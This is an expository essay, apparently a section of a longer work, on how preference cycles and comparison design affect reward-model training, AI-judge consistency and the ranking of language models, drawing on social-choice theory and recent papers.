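A reward model's scores put the responses in order, so they cannot reproduce the cycle in the jet-lag example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Of the six possible orders, three agree with two of these three preferences and three agree with only one.

The sizes of the majorities create the same problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, take the case where two-thirds of annotators support each link. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds chance corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The differences around the cycle would therefore have to add up to about 2.08. For any scores at all, however,

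(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, training gives all three responses the same score. This agrees with none of the links, even though the order A, B, C would agree with two. If every label follows the cycle, equal scores give a loss of 0.69 per comparison, or 2.08 for one comparison of each pair. Placing A one point above B and B one point above C gives a loss of 0.31 on each of the first two links but 2.13 on the third. The total rises to 2.75 because the increase on the third link is larger than the combined decrease on the first two.

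Equal scores are arguably the right answer here. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a general requirement that responses with symmetrical positions in people's preferences be equally likely. But equal rewards leave the odds between A, B and C as they were in the starting model, so the trained model won't write them equally often unless the starting model did.

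### Training ranks responses by their average wins

Equal scores are a special case of a more general result. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison from a distribution D, and P(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Writing σ(d) for 1/(1 + e^−d), the Bradley–Terry loss is

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Halpern and colleagues show that this gives one equation for each response y:

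Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z)

The right side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against the sampled responses, and the left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. Against the same opponents, the predicted rate rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF.

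This ranking can place another option above a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2. But across all the pairwise comparisons, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda score. If the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted score for red is about 0.31 higher than for blue, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

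When the majorities form a cycle, the Borda order may agree with only one of them. In the earlier case with 23 voters, A beat B by 12 to 11, B beat C by 13 to 10, and C beat A by 15 to 8. C has 25 votes in total, B has 24 and A has 20, so training ranks them C, B, A, which agrees with the majority only in placing C above A.

Developers get a different ranking if they replace each split vote with the majority's label before training. Every P(y, z) is then 1 or 0, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of its opponents that it beats by majority, so training ranks responses by their Copeland scores. Blue now comes first because it beats both other colours. The 23 voters' three options tie because each beats one other, and the 15–8 majority counts the same as the 12–11 one.

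When the majority labels contain no cycle, no finite set of scores fits them best, because widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss. The scores still rank the options correctly, and in practice the gaps stay finite because developers stop training after a limited time.

Both results assume that the developer has all the relevant preference shares and can give each response any score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text and use the same parameters for every prompt. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a linear reward function, which adds up weighted features, cannot implement the Borda rule. Large networks are more flexible, but the theorem is still an idealization for them.

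Making the reward model more flexible doesn't remove the cycle either. If the model's features don't distinguish A from C, it has to give them the same score. Better features let it score the two differently, but they also expose the cycle, which no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into a part from responses that the model cannot tell apart and a part from preferences that no single score can express. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They obtain a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

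### The choice of pairs works like an agenda

The Borda theorem implies that the ranking depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison. This is clearest when one pair is missing from the data. Suppose every label follows the jet-lag cycle, either because every annotator chooses the response that wins on most criteria or because the developer keeps only the majority label for each pair.

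| Pair left out | Labels in the dataset | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | A over B, B over C | A, B, C |
| A against B | B over C, C over A | B, C, A |
| B against C | C over A, A over B | C, A, B |

In each case, the response that ranks first is the one whose only defeat is missing from the dataset. The three datasets contain the same comparisons as the three amendment agendas for this example, and they produce the same winners. For instance, an agenda that brings in A last never compares A with C.

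The resulting reward model can also look better than it is. If the dataset keeps the votes at two-thirds to one-third and omits only the comparison between A and C, training scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. These scores fit the remaining data perfectly, but they imply that 80% of annotators would prefer A to C, when the true figure is 33%.

Including all three pairs solves the problem only if their shares are balanced. Suppose every label again follows the cycle, but A against B makes up 50% of the data, B against C 30%, and C against A 20%. With a, b and c for the three scores, the loss is

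L = 0.5 log(1 + e^−(a − b)) + 0.3 log(1 + e^−(b − c)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^−(c − a))

Setting its derivatives to zero gives

0.5 σ(b − a) = 0.3 σ(c − b) = 0.2 σ(a − c)

Each term is a pair's share of the data times the chance that the scores give to the losing response. It measures how strongly that pair pushes its two scores apart. Each response wins one pair and loses another, so the upward and downward pushes on its score must balance. The solution puts A about 0.90 above B and B about 0.07 above C. These scores give A a 72% chance of beating C, although C is labeled better in every comparison of the two in the dataset.

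Rotating the shares changes the winner.

| A against B | B against C | C against A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | A, B, C |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | B, C, A |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | C, A, B |

The gaps are 0.90 and 0.07 in every row. If the dataset keeps the two-thirds votes instead of majority labels, the rankings stay the same and the gaps shrink to about 0.28 and 0.02.

Such shares can arise without anyone choosing them. The first row would arise if the starting model wrote B 48% of the time, A 32% and C 19%, and the developer drew pairs from its responses at random. A comes first because it beats B, the response that the model writes most often.

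Near-copies have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues consider this especially likely with language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the data cover every pair equally, so A, B and C tie. If the developer adds a paraphrase of C, B beats two of its three opponents and moves into first place. A paraphrase of A would put C first, and a paraphrase of B would put A first.

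Unequal numbers of comparisons can distort the ranking even without a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the majorities form a consistent ranking but the fitted scores don't reproduce it.

The next stage of training enlarges these gaps. When β, the strength of training, is 10, as in the earlier example, a gap of only 0.07 doubles the odds between two responses. If training begins with the starting model that wrote A 32% of the time and the data keep the two-thirds votes, the ideal trained model would write A about 89% of the time. With majority labels, it would write A more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases, two-thirds of the annotators still prefer C to A.

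### When can any reward model match the majorities?

In the red and blue example, scores that match every majority exist, but training on split votes doesn't find them. Scores match a majority if they give its choice the higher score, whatever the size of the gap. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle. Without a cycle, the majority relation is a ranking, and any scores in that order match every majority.

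They then ask how likely cycles are under the Luce model, a standard model of random rankings. Each response has a positive weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time without replacement, with chances proportional to the weights. If there are at least three annotators and all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least

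1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, and each group independently has a chance of at least p of forming a cycle, the chance that no group forms one is at most (1 − p)^(n/3). With three annotators and equal weights, p is 1/18, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 99.7% for 300. These figures are cautious, since the random baseline in *Beyond Arrow* lacked a full ranking in 86% of cases with nine options.

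Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences, but this depends heavily on their random model of preferences. Cycles become much rarer if one response is clearly better than another. With three annotators and three responses weighted 9, 3 and 1, the chance of a cycle falls from 5.6% to 0.8%. The constants in the theorem depend on the limits of the weights and the number of annotators, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for the four or nine responses a developer might collect for a prompt.

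The Luce model also implies that a large population has no cycle, unless some weights are equal, in which case there are ties. A randomly chosen person prefers X to Y with probability w(X)/(w(X) + w(Y)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r equal to log w, so a reward model can represent the population perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise from sampling only a few annotators. They matter if those annotators are the only people whose preferences count, but they aren't evidence that it is common for cycles to persist however many annotators take part, as the jet-lag cycle does.

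A real cycle does not always affect which response comes first, as the example with D second on every criterion showed. In a similar case from Liu, Long and colleagues, a fourth response beats each of the three in the cycle with 51% to 53% of the votes. If the data cover all pairs equally, the fourth response also has the highest Borda score, so ordinary training ranks it first. The reward model still ranks some of the other three incorrectly, and this affects the language model's training if it seldom writes the best response and mostly gets rewards for the other three.

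Liu, Long and colleagues prove that Condorcet winners also become rare under the Luce model. With three annotators, the chance of one shrinks roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and with more annotators the rate approaches 1/n. This result again applies to small groups. In the whole population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, unless another response has the same weight.

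### When RLHF still finds the Condorcet winner

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward training succeeds in practice, even if it can pass over a Condorcet winner, because of how developers collect labels. Paying two people to judge every comparison would double the cost, so Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair. Without split votes, the Borda and Copeland rankings are the same. A response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest score, and if the labels form a full ranking, training reproduces it.

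The guarantee requires a label for every pair of responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues point to OpenAI's practice of showing annotators four to nine responses to rank, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. If one annotator ranks all the responses, the labels for that prompt cannot form a cycle. A cycle can occur when different people label different pairs, and the guarantee also covers those datasets.

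A more serious limit is that the result concerns the Condorcet winner among the labels, which may differ from the annotators' Condorcet winner. In the five-person example, suppose the developer picks one person at random to label each pair. Red always beats green, and blue has a 60% chance of beating each of them.

| Winner among the labels | Chance |
|---|---|
| Blue, the group's Condorcet winner | 36% |
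| Red | 40% |
| None, because the labels form a cycle | 24% |

Training will rank blue first only when the labels happen to favour it twice. If the dataset has many similar prompts, each labelled by different people, a reward model that treats the prompts alike will tend to fit the shares of people who prefer each response, so training again approaches the Borda ranking, with red first.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", since it follows from the cost of labels. They recommend that developers who can afford several annotators per pair train on majority labels. They prove that, with complete votes, training on majority labels finds the Condorcet winner if one exists and respects unanimous preferences. The single-label method can fail to respect unanimous preferences. If the only labels are A over B, B over C, and C over A, all the labels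 for A and B favour A, yet the two receive equal scores.

### How one production pipeline handles cyclic labels

Developers of reward models seldom describe what they do with cycles. An exception is the team of Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained eight reward models at Skywork AI and described them in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The main models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and were trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million public ones. The team accepts that preferences may be partly cyclic and describes the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for such preferences. They expect cycles mainly where responses are nearly tied, where a task has several defensible answers, or where groups of annotators disagree.

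Their first safeguard is to identify the pairs most likely to cause problems. Language models label each pair's task, how objective the choice is and how controversial it is. They label about three-quarters of the pairs as objective and a similar share as low in controversy. Human annotators prioritize these pairs and discard any for which they cannot decide which response is better.

The researchers then repeatedly train a reward model and test it on pairs that people have checked. In each round, they retrieve up to eight new pairs similar to each one the model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence, and AI judges label them using human-labelled examples as a guide. This directs more labelling to areas where a single score fits poorly.

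The last safeguard applies to the large pool of unchecked data. The researchers train a separate "gold" reward model on only human-verified pairs. They keep an existing label if it agrees with the gold model and with either the best of their other reward models or the AI judges. In an experimental version, they also reverse some of the discarded labels and add those pairs to the training data.

This filter removes cycles without having to detect them. The gold model gives each response a single score, so it can agree with at most two links of any three-response cycle. If it ranks the jet-lag responses A, B, C, the label for C over A fails the test, and the developer drops or reverses it. Dropping it produces the first dataset in the table of missing pairs, where A wins. The gold model's existing ranking therefore determines which majority is discarded, and the next reward model receives data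 with no sign of the conflict.

That is an improvement if the discarded label was a mistake. On a sample of checked data, the researchers' full method, which combines AI judges, human guidance and retrieved examples, agreed with the human labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. For the final filter, they report 86% agreement on the pairs they kept and 92% on those they reversed. These figures measure agreement on individual pairs, so they don't show how many cycles the pipeline removed or how many of those were real. The Skywork researchers acknowledge that their structured guidelines may miss minority preferences and that one reward model may not capture everyone's preferences.

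In early experiments, they also left conflicts in the data and found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial features such as text formatting. They consider these experiments too preliminary for firm conclusions. In the ideal theory, balanced data gives the responses in a cycle equal scores, but these results suggest that a real network may not. When the preference labels conflict, some pattern from other prompts may determine the order.

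*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports better results in response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning after removing cycles from preference data, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. The improvement is weaker evidence for that inference than it may seem, because a benchmark that accepts only one order of responses will tend to favour data without contradictions, whether the cycles came from careless labels or conflicting criteria.

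## How do cycles and comparison order affect the ranking of AI systems?

Cycles can also arise when developers, researchers and customers rank finished AI systems. Here the options are whole systems instead of responses, and the voters can be performance metrics, AI judges or people.

### Metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* provides the most detailed evidence on metrics. It mainly uses HELM results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. HELM is an evaluation suite that records speed and output length as well as accuracy. On the formal logic questions, three of the models form a cycle.

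| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Few people would choose GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 on that basis, since it is 25 points less accurate, only 0.08 seconds faster, and its answers are shorter by only a fraction of a byte. Counting the metrics each model wins gives these small leads the same weight as the large one. Length also matters little here, because a multiple-choice question can be answered with a single letter.

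The paper's search found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, yet the majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The first and second figures seem to conflict mostly because one counts subjects and the other counts individual cases.

The search counted a subject as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics. There are 1,540 ways to choose three of the 22 models and 20 ways to choose three of the six metrics, so each subject had 30,800 combinations that could produce a cycle. If each combination had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being cyclic, about 95% of subjects would still contain at least one cycle.

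For the other figure, the researchers fixed 83 sets of models, most with three to five members, and 42 sets of metrics, then checked every combination on every subject. This larger test used time, length and four versions of accuracy, which differ only in how strictly an answer must match the correct one. The search instead used time, one measure of accuracy, two of length and two of the probability that a model assigns to text.

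These four near-copies explain much of the high rate, as the results for three metrics at a time show.

| Metrics | Cases with a transitive majority relation |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one of time or length | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, time and length | 80.84% |

In the middle row, the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree and form a majority over the third, so accuracy alone effectively determines the result. Only the bottom row has three distinct criteria.

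With distinct criteria, cycles were slightly more common than chance would predict. For sets of three models, 98.34% of three-metric cases were transitive. Almost all the failures must come from the bottom row, which makes up a fifth of the cases. About 8% of the trios in that row therefore formed a cycle, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. A few trios that behave alike in many subjects could explain the difference, but the result does not support the hope that trade-offs between real metrics make cycles rare.

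The paper applies the same tests to two collections of simpler classifiers, PMLB and OpenML.

| Benchmark | Metrics | Full majority ranking | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, time, length | 3,825 of 4,731 (81%) | 3,965 (84%) |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 51 of 63 (81%) | 60 (95%) |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 40 of 80 (50%) | 61 (76%) |

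PMLB compares six classifiers and OpenML seven, more than most of the HELM sets, and having more systems to compare by itself makes a full ranking less likely. PMLB still does well at producing one, probably because its three metrics all measure aspects of accuracy under disturbance, whereas OpenML weighs accuracy against two measures of speed.

Many benchmarks avoid cycles by averaging each system's ranks or its win rates, which give the same order. The drawback, as with responses, is that adding a system can reverse the order of two others. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models by average rank, ahead of a larger Qwen1.5 model and GPT-3.5. It fell behind both when the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 is faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

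The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. This figure also comes from searching many pairs, since 15 models form 105 pairs and one reversal was enough for a subject to count. It shows that reversals are easy to find, but not that a typical pair of models is likely to change places.

### A procedure for choosing a system

*Beyond Arrow* recommends that benchmark designers first test whether the metrics' rankings are single-peaked or meet another condition that guarantees an overall ranking. If they don't, the designers should compute the majority relation directly and report the overall ranking if there is one. If there isn't, they should look for a system that beats every other. If no system does, they should report the top cycle as a shortlist, together with the conflicting comparisons inside it, and choose from it according to the purpose of the evaluation. When accuracy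 matters most, for example, they would choose the most accurate system on the shortlist.

On OpenML, 19 datasets reached this last step, and in 18 of them the shortlist left out at least one of the seven classifiers. Someone still has to decide which criterion matters most, although counting metrics was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. But the decision now applies only to the shortlisted systems, and readers can see where it was needed.

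A clear ranking can also be fragile. The researchers randomly resampled the test questions in the HELM cases that had a full ranking by accuracy, time and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the new samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. Changes of up to 10% in the models' running times could change the winner in 14% of cases and the ranking in a third.

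All these votes come from machine measurements, not human judgements of responses. The criteria people use to judge responses are harder to measure and seldom include running time.

### Position, baseline and elimination

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers often ask an AI judge which of two answers is better. Three of the researchers' choices can change the resulting ranking, and their effects are easy to confuse.

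| Choice | What it determines | Can it matter without a cycle? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the prompt | Which of two answers the judge reads first | Yes, even with only two answers | Compare each pair in both orders |
| Baseline | The one system that all the others face | Yes | Use other baselines, or compare all pairs |
| Order of elimination | Which answers meet before one drops out | Not for the winner, if the judge is consistent | Redraw the bracket |

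Position bias can produce a cycle or a consistent ranking that has nothing to do with the answers themselves. Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C in pairs and always picks the one it reads first. If it reads A before B, B before C, and C before A, its choices form a cycle. If it reads A before both others and B before C, its choices rank A first, B second and C third.

The effect of the baseline is different because the other systems are compared only with the baseline, never with each other. In the jet-lag cycle, with C as the baseline, B beats C and A loses to C, so the ranking is B, C, A, although A beats B. With A as the baseline the ranking is C, A, B, and with B it is A, B, C. A reward model produces the same three rankings when one pair is missing from its data. A baseline can also mislead without a cycle. If A wins 60% of the time against C and B wins 65%, B ranks higher,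 even if A narrowly beats B in a direct comparison.

### How consistent are AI judges?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both far weaker than current models, as judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with answers from many models. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the probability it assigned to each answer.

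The researchers first counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent. They treated probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties, and their count includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge who misses small differences would produce this pattern without having cyclic preferences. They also give results without the tie band, in which almost every inconsistency is a real cycle.

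| Judge and models compared | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, models far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, models of similar quality | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models far apart | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models of similar quality | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo formed more cycles when the models being compared were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo formed few cycles, but this doesn't show that it judged well. Position affected at least one of its choices on more than 96% of the instructions, and averaging the two orders left many of its probabilities close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards long answers, then decided the result. A judge that always picks the longer answer never forms a cycle, even if the shorter answers are often better.

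The researchers also measured how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, even when there is no cycle. Under that model, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

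Deviations of this size were enough to make the ranking depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare all pairs among 20 models, then ranked the models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place. The rankings may still be similar overall, because four swaps between neighbours are enough to move eight of the 20 models.

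The models' average win rates contained no cycle, so the baseline effect did not depend on one. A cycle did appear when the researchers kept one randomly chosen judgement for each comparison instead of averaging four. Qwen1.5-72B then beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A leaderboard that saves money by asking the judge only once per comparison is therefore more exposed to cycles.

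### How much is due to position bias?

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging its judgments over both orders reduced inconsistencies by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order. But Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, because some inconsistencies remained on instructions where position never changed the judge's choice. They suggest that the judge sometimes applies criteria that produce cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors.

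For the three most similar models, there is little evidence for this second cause. Position had changed at least one choice on 67 of the 68 inconsistent instructions. The other was among the 217 instructions on which every choice was stable. Stable choices are also most likely when one answer is clearly better, so closely matched answers could explain both the position effects and the inconsistencies.

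A test of different prompts gives better evidence that something besides sensitivity to position is involved. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing, the number of stable instructions rose from 217 to 301, but inconsistencies also rose, from 68 to 153 (or from 23 to 47 without the tie band). So a judge can become less sensitive to position and still form more cycles. Giving the judge a checklist of questions to consider barely reduced inconsistencies, from 68 to 64.

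### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues avoided depending on one baseline by running a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They judged the ranking by its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from people's choices between models' answers. They measured agreement by the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. After adjusting for answer length, it rose from 82.1% with the fixed baseline to 86.3% with the tournament.

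Twenty models form 190 pairs. With the length adjustment, switching from a fixed baseline to a round robin increased the number of pairs ranked in the same order as by people's choices from 173 to 177. Without the adjustment, the switch increased it from 155 to 160. Adjusting the fixed-baseline ranking for length made a much larger difference than switching to a round robin, increasing the number from 155 to 173.

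A round robin does not remove a cycle. It makes the ranking depend on which models are in the pool instead of on one baseline, just as a ranking of responses depends on which responses are compared.

Round robins also require many comparisons. A model joining 20 others needs 20, each over the whole set of instructions. Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which needs fewer. SWIM first compares the new model with a random opponent to give it a provisional score, then repeatedly compares it with the model closest in score that it has not yet been compared with. This takes about log₂ n comparisons for n existing models, or five for 20.

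SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin, regardless of the number of models. But SWIM uses each result to choose the next opponent, so its ranking again depends somewhat on order. The published results are averages over 2,000 trials, so we can't tell from them how much one model's place could vary with the order in which models enter.

### Training a more consistent judge

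In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make judges more consistent by filtering their training data. They used Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, to compare answers from 14 models, and trained a much smaller Qwen model to imitate its choices. They then tested the smaller model on answers from seven other models.

They report that 68% of Qwen2.5-Max's test results were non-transitive. This figure is the share of answers that belong to some loop of preferences, including loops that run through ties, so it is not comparable with Xu and colleagues' percentages. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one mistake puts all seven in a loop, so the measure is 100%, although only five of the 35 possible trios form a cycle.

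The filter ranks the responses in each cycle by their number of wins and drops the labels that disagree with that ranking, about 20% of the data. In the jet-lag cycle, each response has one win, so the filter treats all three as tied and drops all three labels. The Skywork filter would instead keep two of the labels, leaving one response as the winner.

Training on the filtered data reduced the share of answers in loops from 64.3% to 50.5%. Dropping a random 20% of the data instead had little effect, so the improvement did not come from having less data. Some of the improvement may come from reduced position bias, because when swapping the order of two answers produces contradictory labels, the filter drops at least one of those labels.

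Agreement with human annotators rose only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. If most of the discarded labels had been mistakes, one might expect a larger gain. Filtering may have made the judge apply one standard consistently, but not necessarily the standard people use.

### Knockout selection by AI judges

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, graded answers with a knockout bracket. They paired the answers to a question at random, and an AI judge scored both answers in each pair. The higher-scoring answer advanced until one was left. Each answer's grade was the average of all its scores.

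In a test of the knockout method, three Llama models served as judges of university exam answers and translations. The average correlation with experts' scores was 0.405 when the judge graded each answer alone, and 0.475 with the knockout method when the judge saw each pair in both orders. But for the largest judge, the knockout method lowered the correlation on translations from 0.397 to 0.268.

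More rounds did not reliably improve the grades. On the exams, the correlation was about 0.08 higher for answers that survived the first round than for those that did not, but on the translations it was about 0.08 lower.

The experiments did not test the effect of a different draw, but some effects follow from the format. If the judge's preferences form a cycle among the top answers, the draw can decide the winner. The draw also determines which opponent each answer is scored alongside, and most answers get only one or two scores. An answer that meets an unusually good opponent in the first round has no later score to offset that comparison.

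The places below first depend on the draw even if the judge is perfectly consistent. With eight answers in a balanced bracket, the best and second-best meet before the final in three out of seven draws, so the losing finalist is at best the third-best answer. This matters if a developer wants to keep the top two answers or produce a ranking, rather than only find the best answer.

### Leaderboards based on people's choices

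Chatbot Arena's data come closest to a test of whether people's votes rank AI systems consistently. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined the public records for a selection of models. Most votes favored GPT-4 over each of the others, but the majorities among the rest did not form a full ranking. First place in this group was therefore secure, but the order below it depended on how the votes were combined. Some of the conflicts may be due to chance, since a sample can easily reverse a majority close to 50%.

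*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) notes that such leaderboards have traditionally used scores such as Bradley–Terry's, which cannot represent a cycle. It proposes reporting a set of winners instead, with a separate set for each kind of prompt, because one system may be best at mathematics and another at writing.

They find the winners by treating evaluation as a game. Two players each choose a system, or assign probabilities to several, and each wants voters to prefer their system to the other player's. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their choice. Social choice theorists call the equilibrium distribution a maximal lottery, and no system beats it on average. If one system beats all the others, it gets all the probability. In a symmetrical cycle of three systems, each gets a third, and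 all three count as winners.

Voters see only a few systems for each prompt, so the developer must estimate the missing comparisons, and errors in these estimates can change the equilibrium. Ma and colleagues' method corrects the estimates so that small errors largely cancel out, and adds a penalty that ensures exactly one equilibrium for each prompt.

In simulations, the method did about as well as Bradley–Terry scores with a similar correction when there was a single voter, whose preferences cannot form a cycle, and better when there were three or more. The researchers then tested it on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with three external judges as the voters. They measured the largest average lead that a rival choice of systems could gain over each method's choice, on a scale where 1 means the rival always wins. The lead was 0.380 for the new method, 0.395 for the corrected Bradley–Terry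 scores and 0.423 for one maximal lottery covering all prompts.

These differences are small, and measuring distance from the equilibrium favors a method that aims for it. A lead of 0.380 also means that the best rival would still win about 69% of the comparisons if there were no ties. On five driving agents, the method did better relative to the corrected scores, with a lead of 0.066 against 0.099. In either setting, a customer who can use only one system must still choose among the winners by some other standard, such as cost.

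## Do weights, priorities or voting rules remove the problem?

A developer who finds a cycle may still need a single response. Weighted sums, priority orders and voting rules can all supply one, but the result then depends on something other than the majorities, such as a weight, the order of the criteria or whether a similar response is included.

### Weighted sums

The scores below give the jet-lag responses the same rankings as before. The last two rows are weighted sums of the scores, with different weights for helpfulness, honesty and brevity.

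| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Brevity | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second. Neither set can produce a cycle, because each gives every response a single number. With these scores, A beats B exactly when the weight on honesty is below one-third, B beats C exactly when the weight on brevity is, and C beats A exactly when the weight on helpfulness is. The old cycle would require all three weights to be below one-third, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

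Tversky studied judges who compare two options one criterion at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. He proved that with three or more criteria, this method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, which makes the method a weighted sum. With equal weights, the three responses in the table tie. If a judge instead takes the square root of each difference, so that large differences count for proportionally less, A has a net advantage over B of 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59, B has the same advantage over C, and C has the same advantage over A. Squaring the differences reverses this cycle.

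The best argument for weights is that they make the trade-off explicit. As Halpern and colleagues point out, reward training already sets trade-offs between values, but it hides how they are made. Other people can criticise a published weight, and the developer can report how much it could change before a different option won. In the example, A wins only if honesty's weight is below one-third.

People may be unable to explain why honesty should get a weight of 0.30 rather than 0.35. Halpern and colleagues describe the relevant trade-offs as tacit and almost impossible to state formally. Tversky made the related point that people find it much easier to compare two candidates' intelligence than to judge the combined effect of intelligence and emotional stability.

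Developers may choose weights because they perform well in testing. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) doubled the weight of a reward for covering the right topics, after testing values on development data. This choice is a reason to expect good results on that test, but it doesn't show that readers value topic coverage twice as much.

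Another option is to learn the weights from people's overall choices. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking annotators to justify their rankings using a fixed list of principles, then training a system to rate responses on each principle and combine the ratings. This leaves the weighting to the annotators. But if they choose whichever response wins on most criteria, no set of weights can reproduce all their choices in the jet-lag example.

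Weighted sums can also exclude a balanced response. Suppose D scores 0.9 on all three criteria. Its total is 0.9 whatever the weights, while the totals of A, B and C always average 1. At least one of them therefore always has a higher total than D, even though none of them scores higher than D on every criterion.

### Putting the criteria on one scale

A weight's effect depends on the scale of the criterion it multiplies. If length is measured in words instead of hundreds of words, the same weight gives it 100 times the effect. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the raw rewards, the second had roughly ten times as much influence on training as the first, and the model was less accurate.

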